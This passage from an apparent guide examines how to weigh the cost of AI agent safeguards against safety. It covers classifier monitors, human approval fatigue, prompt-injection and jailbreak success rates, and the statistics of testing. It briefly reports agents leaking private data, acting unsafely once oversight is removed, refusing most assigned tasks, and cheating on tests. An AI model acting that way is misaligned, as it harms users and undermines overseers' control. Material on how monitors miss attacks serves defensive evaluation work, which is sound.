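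Cutting the sample to a single outcome would remove most of the overhead. In a test of attacks placed directly in the user's request, attacks succeeded against GPT-4o 68.5% of the time with a single outcome, compared with 40.4% with full sampling and 55.5% with no safeguard. It is unclear why a weakened check would be worse than none, but a version with less overhead may not keep any of the benefit.

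Pan and colleagues also report that the method wrongly flags 36.7% of harmless cases and misses 3.9% of harmful ones. The first figure is really the share of tasks the agent failed to complete, as it is for every method in the comparison. The undefended agent, which blocks nothing, has a rate of 43.3% on the same measure. The rate of needless blocks is unknown and could be much lower than 36.7%.

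### Human attention as a cost

Human approval is often the most demanding check, and people review less carefully as the number of requests rises. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally asked the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. But they rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed before starting work, so people do pay attention when the question is rarer and more important.

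To test how carefully people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. At some point in each session, Anthropic replaced the text of an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

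Real users may be more careful than the testers, who were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Still, the decline over a session is a reason to doubt that a person who approves hundreds of actions a day provides much protection.

Suppose each approval takes five seconds of someone paid $30 an hour, which costs about 4.2 cents, and one command in a thousand is dangerous. These figures are invented. Reviewing a thousand commands would cost about $42. At the testers' detection rate, the company would pay about $300 for each dangerous command it caught.

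Auto mode replaces most of these requests. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules first allow actions that can do little damage, such as reading files or editing them inside the project. Everything else goes to a classifier, which at launch ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to influence its decision. The classifier's first stage is quick, outputs a single token and errs towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second stage, which reasons before deciding.

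| Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed (1,000 invented cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms about 20-fold but let through roughly three times as many dangerous actions. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because constant interruptions drive users to switch off the checks, and a quarter of interactive sessions already started with them off. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry, and the system goes back to asking the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

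The 17% miss rate comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. For example, a request to clean up proposed code changes does not authorise overwriting the project's shared history.

Anthropic later strengthened the classifier with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, and its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

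Heaton (2026) reports in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* that no attacks on auto mode succeeded in a test Anthropic commissioned, but that an independent researcher's attacks later did in a small sample. Even without safeguards, only 0.09% of attempts against the Claude models in the commissioned test succeeded, so that test could show little about how much protection auto mode adds.

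Auto mode therefore makes the most sense for people who would otherwise approve everything or switch the checks off. Anthropic recommends careful human review for important changes to live systems, and says the 17% miss rate is arguably a step backwards for anyone who already reviews every action carefully.

A small amount of human attention can also recover much of the work that strict rules block. *ClawGuard* (2026) writes rules for each task and refers doubtful actions to the user. When the user refused every such request, the agent kept 87.4% of its original usefulness. With up to three approvals per task, few enough that a person might read each request, it kept 95.1%, and the system used only about 5% more tokens than the unguarded agent.

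### Must strong protection be expensive?

The first version of Anthropic's classifiers for dangerous requests cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it increased computation by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a version that read questions and answers together more than halved successful jailbreaks but used 50% more computation.

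Anthropic then put a lightweight check before the compute-intensive one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that this reduced the overhead by a factor of 5.4 with similar robustness. Next, Anthropic used a probe as the first check. A probe is a very small classifier that reads signals the model already produces internally, so it needs almost no extra computation.

The final system is better than the first and far cheaper. It adds about 1% to computing costs and refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of real use. Attackers found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google DeepMind, likewise reports that probes outperformed language models at spotting misuse while costing less than a ten-thousandth as much.

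These probes look for dangerous conversations, which is easier than judging whether a user wanted a particular file deleted. Results for agents are more mixed. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) used six open models to test probes that scan tool results for hidden instructions. Probes with standard training raised false alarms on 41% to 80% of clean conversations. They had partly learned irrelevant features, such as a text's length and its position in the conversation.

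False alarms add cost even when the probe itself is nearly free, because each one triggers the slower second check. If that check added 20% to the cost of a run, a probe that flagged 80% of clean traffic would add 16%, and one that flagged 4% would add 0.8%. Kale and Vishwanath cut false alarms to between 4% and 27% by adding harmless examples that resemble attacks to the training data, and the probes still caught a median of 95% of the attacks that had fooled the agent. In applications outside the training data, false alarms stayed low but detection was less reliable.

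A probe also needs access to the model's internal signals. Companies that run open-weight models can train their own probes, while those that buy a model through an API depend on the provider for them. The safeguards that made the largest difference to Anthropic's browser agent were also not included with API access by default. As a result, some developers may have to pay for a slower external check even though a cheaper one exists.

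## Which measures combine cost with safety?

For ordinary mistakes, expected total cost is the most useful measure of whether a safer configuration is worth the extra money. It adds the average loss from unsafe actions to the cost of running the agent. This measure is misleading when losses are rare and enormous, and the risk from attackers who can keep trying has to be assessed separately. Public evaluations rarely report spending and unsafe actions on the same runs, so they seldom supply the numbers for these calculations.

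### Finishing the task does not make a run safe

A test published in June 2026 by the AI safety institutes of Korea and Singapore gives little evidence that agents with higher task scores are also safer. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, describe 12 office and personal tasks with no attacker. Three large, unnamed models attempted each task ten times at each institute. A fourth model graded the runs against yes-or-no criteria for correctness and for safety, such as whether any email contained an API key.

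In one task, the agent wrote help articles for a public website using customer support records and an internal wiki. In the Korean institute's runs, Models A and B both met all the correctness criteria, but Model A met 58.3% of the safety criteria and Model B met 96.7%. Model A kept publishing information that should have stayed private. In another task, a pushy customer demanded supplier names and prices. In Singapore's runs, Models A and C did everything the task required but broke at least one safety rule every time, while Model B never broke one.

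An agent can also look safe because it fails early. If it never sends an email, it cannot leak anything in one. The institutes therefore marked a safety criterion as not applicable when the agent had not taken the step that created the risk, and left it out of the safety score. In one set of runs, 19.1% of the safety criteria for Model C were not applicable and so went untested.

Agents look better when scored on single criteria than on whole runs. Across both institutes, the models met 80% to 100% of the safety criteria, but only 15% to 58% of runs were fully correct and fully safe, because a run with even one failed criterion doesn't count.

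Developers also have to count safe completions run by run, because multiplying the overall correctness and safety rates doesn't reliably give the share of runs that were both. On the Korean tasks in Singapore's runs, Model A was fully correct in 71% of runs and fully safe in 46%. If correctness and safety were unrelated, about 33% of runs would have been both, but only 21% were.

The software around the model, called the harness, also affects results. On the six tasks Singapore designed, Model B completed 58% of runs correctly and safely with Singapore's harness and 35% with Korea's.

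### What each joint measure hides

Cost per safe completion doesn't distinguish an agent that leaks payroll data from one that gives up halfway, since both spend money without producing a safe completion. It can also make an agent that does almost nothing look better than it is.

An agent can achieve a low cost per completed task by refusing most tasks. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested security agents on 39 hacking challenges and divided each agent's total spending by the number it solved. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solution, $0.42, because it refused 91% of attempts at almost no cost. It solved the equivalent of fewer than four challenges, while GPT-5.5 solved almost 37 at $1.16 each. The study measured task success, but cost per safe completion would be just as misleading here unless agents also had to meet a minimum completion rate.

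Developers can also give every configuration the same budget and compare how safely each one works within it. Kassianik and colleagues did this for task success by reviewing finished runs and counting any that had spent more than the limit as failures. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76% of the challenges with a limit of $0.80 per attempt and 86% with $2.10. A developer could count safe completions in the same way. The unsafe action rate alone would be misleading, because a tight budget may stop the agent before it reaches a risky step. This method also assumes that the agent is not told about the limit. An agent that is told may take shortcuts, as the experiments with deadlines suggest.

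The cost–safety frontier keeps cost and safety separate, so nobody has to put a price on harm, but it leaves the developer with several configurations to choose from. Some of these can be worse than they seem, because a random mix of two others may be both cheaper and safer on average. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024), an early argument for reporting agents' costs, points out that a developer can get any average between two agents by choosing between them at random.

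In the inbox agent example from the first section, configuration B costs $0.35 per task with 2% unsafe actions, and D costs $0.10 with 9%. Sending 60% of tasks to B and the rest to D costs $0.25 on average, with 4.8% unsafe actions. A new configuration that cost $0.25 with 6% unsafe actions would be on the frontier because no single configuration is both cheaper and safer, but the mixture would be safer at the same cost. The mixture is a simple router, and it loses this advantage if attackers can steer their requests to D.

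A frontier can also compare several kinds of safety at once. *Beyond Benchmark Islands* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored 13 models on reliability, robustness, safety, social and ethical behaviour, and operation under constraints, using 100 simulated scenarios. One model dominates another if it scores at least as well on all five measures and better on at least one. The frontier consists of the models that no other model dominates. By the published scores, these are GLM-5 and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested. Llama 3.1 8B even dominates the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. The comparison leaves out cost, and including it could add cheaper models to the frontier.

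### The break-even loss

To choose a point on the frontier, a company has to estimate what an unsafe action would cost it. If a configuration costs *c* per task, takes an unsafe action with probability *p*, and each unsafe action causes a loss *L*, the expected total cost per task is

*c* + *pL*

Suppose a cheap configuration costs $0.10 per task with a 2% chance of an unsafe action, and an expensive one costs $0.50 with a 0.5% chance. Their total costs are equal when

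0.10 + 0.02*L* = 0.50 + 0.005*L*

Subtracting gives 0.015*L* = 0.40, so *L* is about $27. In general, the break-even loss is

*L*\* = (*c*(expensive) − *c*(cheap)) / (*p*(cheap) − *p*(expensive))

The expensive configuration is a better choice than the cheap one only if a typical unsafe action costs more than $27. A payment to the wrong supplier would cost more than that, while a misfiled email that takes someone ten minutes to find would cost less.

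The same calculation determines which of the four invented inbox configurations is best. The table shows each configuration's expected total cost per task for three sizes of loss, and the lowest cost in each column is the best choice.

| Configuration | Loss of $1 | Loss of $10 | Loss of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ($0.60, 1% unsafe) | $0.61 | $0.70 | $1.60 |
| B ($0.35, 2% unsafe) | $0.37 | $0.55 | $2.35 |
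| C ($0.40, 4% unsafe) | $0.44 | $0.80 | $4.40 |
| D ($0.10, 9% unsafe) | $0.19 | $1.00 | $9.10 |

D is best for losses below about $3.60, B for losses between about $3.60 and $25, and A for losses above $25. C is off the frontier, so it is never best.

Unfinished tasks also cost money because a person has to do them. D completes 86% of tasks and B completes 90%. If each unfinished task takes $2 of someone's time, this adds 8 cents per task to D's cost relative to B's, and the break-even loss between them falls from about $3.60 to $2.40.

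The break-even loss depends heavily on the difference between two small probabilities, which is hard to measure. In the first example, the break-even loss would be $80 instead of $27 if the true difference were 0.5 percentage points instead of 1.5. If the two configurations were equally safe, no loss could justify the higher price.

An attack success rate cannot be used as *p* in this formula because it covers only runs in which someone attacks. The developer has to multiply it by the share of runs that meet an attack, then add the risk of unsafe actions in ordinary runs. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes single-attempt success rates of 3.1% against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.2% against Claude Opus 5 on the Gray Swan benchmark. If one run in a thousand meets such an attack, choosing Opus 5 over GPT-5.6 Sol prevents about 29 successful attacks per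 million runs. Spending an extra 10 cents per run on Opus 5 would then be worthwhile only if each successful attack cost more than about $3,400. An attack on a shop assistant that can offer small discounts may never cost that much, but an attack on an agent with access to a company's bank account easily could.

### Why averages fail for rare disasters

The formula treats *L* as a single number, although some unsafe actions cost thousands of times as much as others. Suppose an agent makes a $5 mistake in 2% of runs and destroys a database worth $1 million in one run out of 100,000. The small mistakes cost an average of 10 cents per run, and the disaster costs an average of $10. There is about a 99% chance that the disaster won't occur in a test of 1,000 runs. The developer would then estimate the average loss at 10 cents per run, about a hundredth of the true figure.

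Even a correct average cost can be a poor guide to whether a company can afford to run an agent. An average of $10 per run might be affordable for a large company that can absorb an occasional loss of $1 million, but one such loss would bankrupt a company with $500,000 in the bank, despite the savings from uneventful runs.

Safety-critical industries handle this by setting specific targets for the probability of catastrophic failures, according to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). The paper defines an agent's safety by how severe the consequences of its failures are, and measures it separately from how often the agent succeeds. A developer could set a similar limit for an agent, requiring that the chance of losing more than $100,000 stay below one in a million runs, and then choose the cheapest configuration that meets it. Averaging only the worst 5% of outcomes, as one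 of the safeguards described earlier does, also gives more weight to disasters.

Neither method helps if the disaster never occurs in testing. Qi and colleagues note that standard tests often leave out rare events with severe consequences. One remedy is to estimate how often an agent has the opportunity to cause harm and how often it does so when given the opportunity, then multiply the two. For example, an agent might have the opportunity to delete a live database in one of every 10,000 logged runs, and delete it in 10% of staged tests. The estimated risk is then one in 100,000 runs. Measuring the 10% in staged tests takes far fewer runs than waiting for a deletion to happen by chance.

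Qi and colleagues also weight each failure by its severity. They rate every scenario from 1 to 5, add up the ratings of the scenarios a model failed, and divide by the total for all scenarios. GLM-5 did best with 0.153, and Qwen3-Next-80B did worst with 0.587. This improves on counting every failure equally, but the scale is too narrow to reflect financial losses, because the worst failure counts only five times as much as the mildest. In the example above, the database was worth 200,000 times what the small mistake cost.

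Failures that happen together cause a related problem. Suppose two checking models each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, both miss the same action only 1% of the time. If they miss the same actions, the rate stays at 10%. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites evidence that agents built on the same model often fail together, so multiplying their failure rates is invalid. A company that runs a thousand copies of one agent also risks having many of them misled by the same hostile web page on the same day. Compared with the same failures spread over a year, this may not raise the average loss per run, but it makes the losses on the worst day much larger.

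### When an attacker can keep trying

Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 3.1% of attempts. If attempts were independent, the earlier formula for repeated risks, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, would give about a 38% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. The measured figure was 20.0%. The next table gives the same comparison for other models, using figures from Schneier and, for Opus 4.5, an earlier Gray Swan test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

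| Model | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7% | 5.5% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

The measured rate is lower in every row, and for Opus 4.5 the gap grows with the number of attempts. This is probably because some targets are much weaker than others. A failed attack makes it more likely that the target is a strong one, so the next attempt has a below-average chance of success.

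A simple model with invented numbers reproduces the results for Sol. Suppose 22% of the test situations are weak, meaning each attempt has a 14% chance of success, and the rest are immune. The average success rate for a single attempt is then 0.22 × 14%, or 3.1%. Within 15 attempts, an attacker succeeds in about 90% of the weak situations, or 20% of all situations. Other mixtures would fit too, so the 22% is not an estimate of how many situations are weak.

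If something like this is true, hardly any company faces a risk close to the 20% average. The risk is about 90% for a company whose agent works in a weak situation and almost zero for the rest. Allowing more than 15 attempts would raise the average only slightly, and fixing the weak situations would remove most of the risk. A developer therefore needs results for each type of task as well as the overall rate.

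The gap also means that the success rate for one attempt is not a reliable basis for calculating the risk from repeated attacks. The formula overestimated that risk in all five rows, but it could underestimate the risk from an attacker who learns from each failure. Comparisons between models also depend on the number of attempts. Attackers were about 15 times as successful against Sol as against Opus 5 with one attempt, and ten times as successful with 15 attempts.

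Even thousands of failed attacks do not show that an agent is safe. Willison describes a public challenge in which people sent about 6,000 emails to an assistant running on Claude Opus 4.6 to try to make it reveal a secret. None succeeded. If the attempts had been independent and equally good, this would rule out a success rate above about 0.05% with 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who sent 1,000 emails would still have a 39% chance of success. The true rate for ordinary attempts may well be far lower, but many of the emails were probably similar, and a more skilled attacker could do better. The challenge cost the defender about $500 in tokens, or 8 cents per attempt.

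### What an attack costs the attacker

An evaluator can estimate how much an attacker must spend to succeed, rather than count successful attacks. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, launched a leaderboard based on this idea in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", a prompt technique that gets a model to answer more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one, if it exists, would cost more than $14,000.

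Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, explain how they build up the dollar figure. It is roughly the product of three quantities:

price per attempt × techniques tried before one works × attempts per technique

The price per attempt comes from the model's token price and the length of the exchange. To estimate how many techniques an attacker must try, the team tested 1,000 random combinations of known tricks on each model. Of these, 63 (about one in 16) worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok and 18 (about one in 56) on Gemini. The calculation also discounts near-copies, because ten versions of one trick reveal only one weakness.

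The number of attempts per technique depends on how carefully the attacker works. Timm and colleagues imagine an attacker who tries each technique on eight requests, discards it if fewer than half succeed, and tests the remaining techniques on about 100 more. A less careful attacker runs the full test on every technique.

These assumptions greatly change the result. For cyberattacks with Grok, dividing the team's total spending by the number of jailbreaks found gives $24 per jailbreak. The attacker who tests in two stages would spend $206 to find one, and the attacker who fully tests everything would spend $954. The ranking of the models stays the same, so the figures are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a jailbreak actually costs.

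They also assume an attacker without much skill. Of the 500 combinations that experts chose, 385 worked on Grok and 231 on Gemini, compared with 63 and 18 of 1,000 random ones, so experts would spend far less on failed techniques. For Fable 5 and Sol, $14,000 is a statistical lower limit that reflects how much FAR.AI tested, so two models with that figure could differ greatly in how hard they are to break.

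The measure includes the model's own price, which distorts comparisons between cheap and expensive models. If a budget model had the same defences as a flagship but cost 80% less per token, attacking it would cost 80% less, and it would appear only a fifth as secure. The lower price does help an attacker who pays for the tokens, but comparing the number of attempts, not dollars, is the better way to tell whether the budget model's defences are weaker.

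An attacker can also reuse a universal jailbreak, so the cost per harmful answer falls with every use. The leaderboard covers people who ask a model for dangerous information, not people who hide instructions in an agent's email. In the second case, the agent's owner pays for the tokens, as in the email challenge. The attacker mainly has to write the messages, set up accounts and risk being caught, and FAR.AI's figures include none of this.

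### Who reports cost and safety together

A company that wants to plot its own cost–safety frontier will find little ready-made data. Artificial Analysis, which already publishes the cost per task of many models, launched a safety index on 1 December 2026. Its *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes a score that combines how often a model refuses harmful requests with how often it answers harmless ones, and plots it against the model's intelligence. The first version excludes malicious tool calls, which are left for later. A reader could compare the safety score with Artificial Analysis' cost per task, but the two figures come from different tests, and refusing a harmful question is a different skill from using a customer database properly.

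*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL; Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to having the necessary data. It reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, and plots accuracy against cost to mark the frontier. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues also used a language model to search the logs of four benchmarks and found harmful actions, such as booking flights with the wrong credit card. The costs and logs come from the same set of runs, but the frontier reflects only accuracy and cost, so an agent that booked the right flight with the wrong card could still help its model reach the frontier.

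| Evaluation | What it reports about cost | What it reports about safety | Dollar cost and unsafe actions on the same runs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues | Working time and number of turns | Mishandled data | No, time only |
| Kassianik and colleagues | Dollars per solution, success at fixed budgets | Refusals | No |
| Qi and colleagues | Nothing in dollars | Five properties, weighted by severity | No |
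| Kapoor and colleagues | Dollars and tokens | Harmful actions found in logs | In the raw data, but not as a joint measure |
| Artificial Analysis | Nothing in the safety index | Refusals of harmful requests | No |
| Timm and colleagues | The attacker's cost | Jailbreaks of models without tools | No |

Several studies of individual safeguards measure cost and safety together. The experiments on customer service agents and on teams of agents in the previous section counted tokens and safe completions on the same runs, though they covered only a few small or older models. The Korean and Singaporean test provides suggestive evidence about speed. In Korea's runs, Model B was generally the fastest and also the safest, while Model C was often the slowest and had the lowest safety score.

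Published costs can also be wrong. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated HAL's figures from its logs. Of 134 runs of whole benchmarks, 70 had double the correct cost because the software counted every model call twice, while 46 were counted correctly. One run of Claude Opus 4.1 was listed at $149.98 but actually cost $74.99. Because only some costs were doubled, the error can change the order of the agents and move an agent on or off the frontier.

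Grading errors distort the other half of the calculation, the number of successes. On an airline customer service benchmark, HAL's general-purpose agent often ended its conversations without triggering the grader, so the software graded only 51% of them and recorded the others as failures. When Liu graded the rest, the agent's accuracy on tasks involving the airline's database rose from 30% to 43%, which closed a 13-point gap with an agent designed for the benchmark. If both errors affected the same agent, its cost per success would appear almost three times too high.

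The logs are unreliable evidence about safety. To check an answer, the grader carried out the correct steps in the same simulated airline system, and the software often saved those steps as if the agent had taken them. Liu found this error in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 records, the agent had done nothing, but the log showed a complete and correct solution. Anyone who used these records to count unsafe actions would credit agents with careful work they never did. HAL's maintainers confirmed the errors in October 2026 and added warnings to the leaderboard, but by 3 November they had not corrected the costs.

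## How should a developer test configurations for cost and safety together?

A developer should run every configuration on the same tasks and record cost, success and unsafe actions for each run. The main difficulty is that unsafe actions are rare, so it can take thousands of runs to tell two fairly safe configurations apart. A much smaller test can still rule out the bad ones. The procedure has seven steps:

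1. Fix the tasks, the tools and the agent's permissions.
2. Write an ordinary, an ambiguous and an attacked version of each task.
3. Change one lever at a time, then test the levers in combination.
4. Record cost, delay, success and unsafe actions on the same runs.
5. Repeat each run.
6. Plot the cost–safety frontier.
7. Retest after every change of model or price.

### Preparing the tasks

Suppose the company with the inbox agent wants to know whether it can safely lower the reasoning effort. It also wants to know whether it is worth pinning the user's rules so that they survive compaction, and whether it is worth adding a safeguard that checks each action before it takes effect. Everything else has to stay the same, including the mailbox, the harness and the exact version of the model. *HEPTABench* (2026), a framework for testing agents on particle physics, treats the provider as part of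 the configuration. Two providers that advertise the same model may differ in how they handle its context or select its words.

The tasks must also allow each setting to affect the results. Pinning helps only after the harness has compacted the history, so a test with inboxes too short to trigger compaction would make it look useless.

In the ordinary version of one task, a known supplier asks for a copy of its own invoice. In the ambiguous version, the request comes from an unfamiliar address, and the sender claims to be the company's new accountant. In the attacked version, the supplier's email contains hidden instructions for the agent to forward every invoice to a stranger.

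A single version can miss a lot. *AURA-Eval* (2026) took 86 cases in which agents had acted safely and removed the human oversight from the scenario. In 45 of them, the agent then acted unsafely. For example, models that had held back customers' personal data shared it once the user had approved sharing in advance and become unavailable. (Whether an agent with advance approval is really misbehaving is debatable, so the company should write down what counts as unsafe before it runs the test.)

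The ordinary version of a task also provides a baseline for the attacked version. In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran 40 terminal tasks with and without hidden instructions, which let them separate the damage done by an attack from failures that would have happened anyway. They also replayed 456 successful attacks on the same models in a different harness, either Claude Code or Codex, and only 102 (22%) still worked. Part of that drop may be chance, since an attack that worked once could fail on a second try even in the original harness. Still, the company should test in the harness it plans to deploy.

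A developer also needs a rule for counting runs that crash. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 produced no usable plan in 229 of 3,240 runs, and the share of such runs differed between the conditions being compared. The study therefore calculated its results three times: without those runs, with all of them counted as safe, and with all of them counted as successful attacks. If the conclusion changes depending on how these runs are counted, the test is inconclusive.

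### Eight configurations of the inbox agent

Combining two effort settings with pinning on or off and the safeguard on or off gives eight configurations. The numbers below are invented. The unsafe action rates cover only the ordinary and ambiguous versions. Results for the attacked versions belong in a separate table because they depend on how many attempts the attacker gets.

| Configuration | Effort | Rules pinned | Safeguard | Cost per task | Unsafe action rate | Tasks completed |
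|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Yes | Yes | 44.1¢ | 0.8% | 91% |
| 2 | High | Yes | No | 40.1¢ | 1.5% | 93% |
| 3 | High | No | Yes | 44.0¢ | 2.5% | 91% |
| 4 | High | No | No | 40.0¢ | 4.0% | 93% |
| 5 | Low | Yes | Yes | 24.1¢ | 1.0% | 88% |
| 6 | Low | Yes | No | 20.1¢ | 2.0% | 90% |
| 7 | Low | No | Yes | 24.0¢ | 5.0% | 88% |
| 8 | Low | No | No | 20.0¢ | 8.0% | 90% |

All eight configurations meet the company's 85% completion requirement. Configuration 5 is cheaper and safer than 2, 3 and 4, and configuration 6 is cheaper and safer than 7. That leaves 1, 5, 6 and 8 on the frontier.

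Configuration 8 is there only because pinning costs a tenth of a cent. By the break-even formula, it is the best choice only if an unsafe action costs the company less than 2 cents. Configuration 6 is best for losses between 2 cents and $4, configuration 5 between $4 and $100, and configuration 1 above $100. These ranges don't account for the cost of unfinished tasks.

Suppose the company runs configuration 4 and changes one lever at a time. Lowering the effort doubles the unsafe action rate from 4% to 8%, so the company might decide that low effort is too dangerous. With the rules pinned, the same change raises the rate only from 1.5% to 2.0%. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of one lever depends on the setting of another. Single changes from configuration 4 lead only to configurations 2, 3 and 8, so the company would miss configuration 6, which has half the cost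 and half the unsafe action rate of configuration 4.

Settings also interact in real agents. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested 432 configurations of a coding agent on each of four scientific tasks. With more time, the small and medium models finished more often but scored worse, while the large model improved on both measures. A developer who tested the time limit on only one of these models could draw the wrong conclusion about another.

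For the same reason, each new model needs its own test. The two Gemini 4 models with very different cheating rates in Gray Swan's test came out only six days apart. A price change usually takes much less work. If the company has logged the number of tokens in each run, it can recalculate the costs and redraw the frontier without repeating any runs. If all prices fell by half, for example, the loss at which configuration 1 becomes worthwhile would drop from $100 to $50.

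### How many runs are enough

One run per task is unreliable even for measuring task success. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran each agent ten times on the same 500 coding tasks. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores was 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the model to always choose the most likely word did not remove the variation. Wiedmann and colleagues found that 42% of the configurations in their experiments finished the task in some runs but not in others, and concluded that comparing configurations takes about five runs of each.

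Five runs may be enough to compare average scores, but rare events need far more. To tell two unsafe action rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ apart, the number of runs of each configuration is roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 7.85 reflects two common standards, a 5% chance of reporting a difference when the configurations are equally safe (the significance level) and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the power). For configurations 6 and 5, with rates of 2% and 1%, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 runs of each. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives about 4,670 runs of each for rates of 1% and 0.5%.

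Running all eight configurations 2,300 times each would cost about $5,900, excluding grading. That would still be too few runs to show whether configuration 1 is safer than configuration 5. Distinguishing their rates of 0.8% and 1.0% would take about 35,000 runs of each, at a total cost of about $24,000.

A test with no failures does not prove that the failure rate is zero either. The highest plausible failure rate, *p*, is the one that would produce *n* runs without a failure only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, so after 300 clean runs the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. To rule out a disaster that happens once in 100,000 tasks, the company would need 300,000 clean runs, which would cost about $72,000 with configuration 5.

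Kaur also calculates how much evidence a test with no failures provides. With 520 prompts, that result is about 14 times as likely if the true failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely if the rate is 0.05% as if it is 0.1%. A clean test of that size therefore provides considerable evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

### Repeated scenarios and paired tasks

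These formulas assume independent runs, and repeats of one scenario are not independent. An agent that misjudges one supplier's email will probably misjudge it again. If the company runs each scenario *m* times, the results are worth about as much as

number of runs / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*]

independent runs, where *ρ* measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Suppose the company reaches 2,300 runs by repeating 230 scenarios ten times. If *ρ* is 0.5, they are worth about 420 independent runs. If *ρ* is 1, they are worth only 230, and a clean result allows a rate of 1.3% instead of 0.13%.

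*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations understate their standard errors, a measure of uncertainty, by 40% to 60%. When each scenario is run several times, the usual remedy is to calculate the uncertainty by resampling whole scenarios rather than single runs.

Attacks can be near-copies too. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which one automated attack tool collected 7,132 working attacks and another collected 4,282. In three of four set-ups, agents retrained on the larger collection were easier to hijack than those retrained on the smaller one. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks, so the larger collection covered few new weaknesses.

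Running every configuration on the same scenarios can make a test more sensitive. To compare the safety of configurations 5 and 6, only the tasks where exactly one of them fails are informative. In the best case, configuration 6 fails on every task that configuration 5 does, plus an equal number of others, and about 800 paired tasks would be enough instead of 2,300. If the two fail on unrelated tasks, pairing doesn't reduce the number needed.

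Comparing many configurations also increases the chance of finding a false difference. Eight configurations make 28 pairs, and even if all eight were equally safe, one or two pairs would be expected to differ at the 5% level by chance. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, corrects for this by requiring stronger evidence when there are more comparisons.

The configuration that wins a noisy test also tends to look better than it is. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of organising an agent on customer service tasks from τ-bench in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*. An agent that planned and checked its work beat the basic agent by 3.75 points on the first 40 tasks, but had no advantage on 40 new ones. Each agent attempted each task twice, so the original lead came from a net difference of three runs out of 80. The company should therefore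 choose a configuration on one set of tasks and confirm the choice on another set large enough to detect the expected difference.

### When the results are misleading

Running a biased test more times does not correct the bias. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that the extra runs can produce a more precise measurement of the wrong kind of work.

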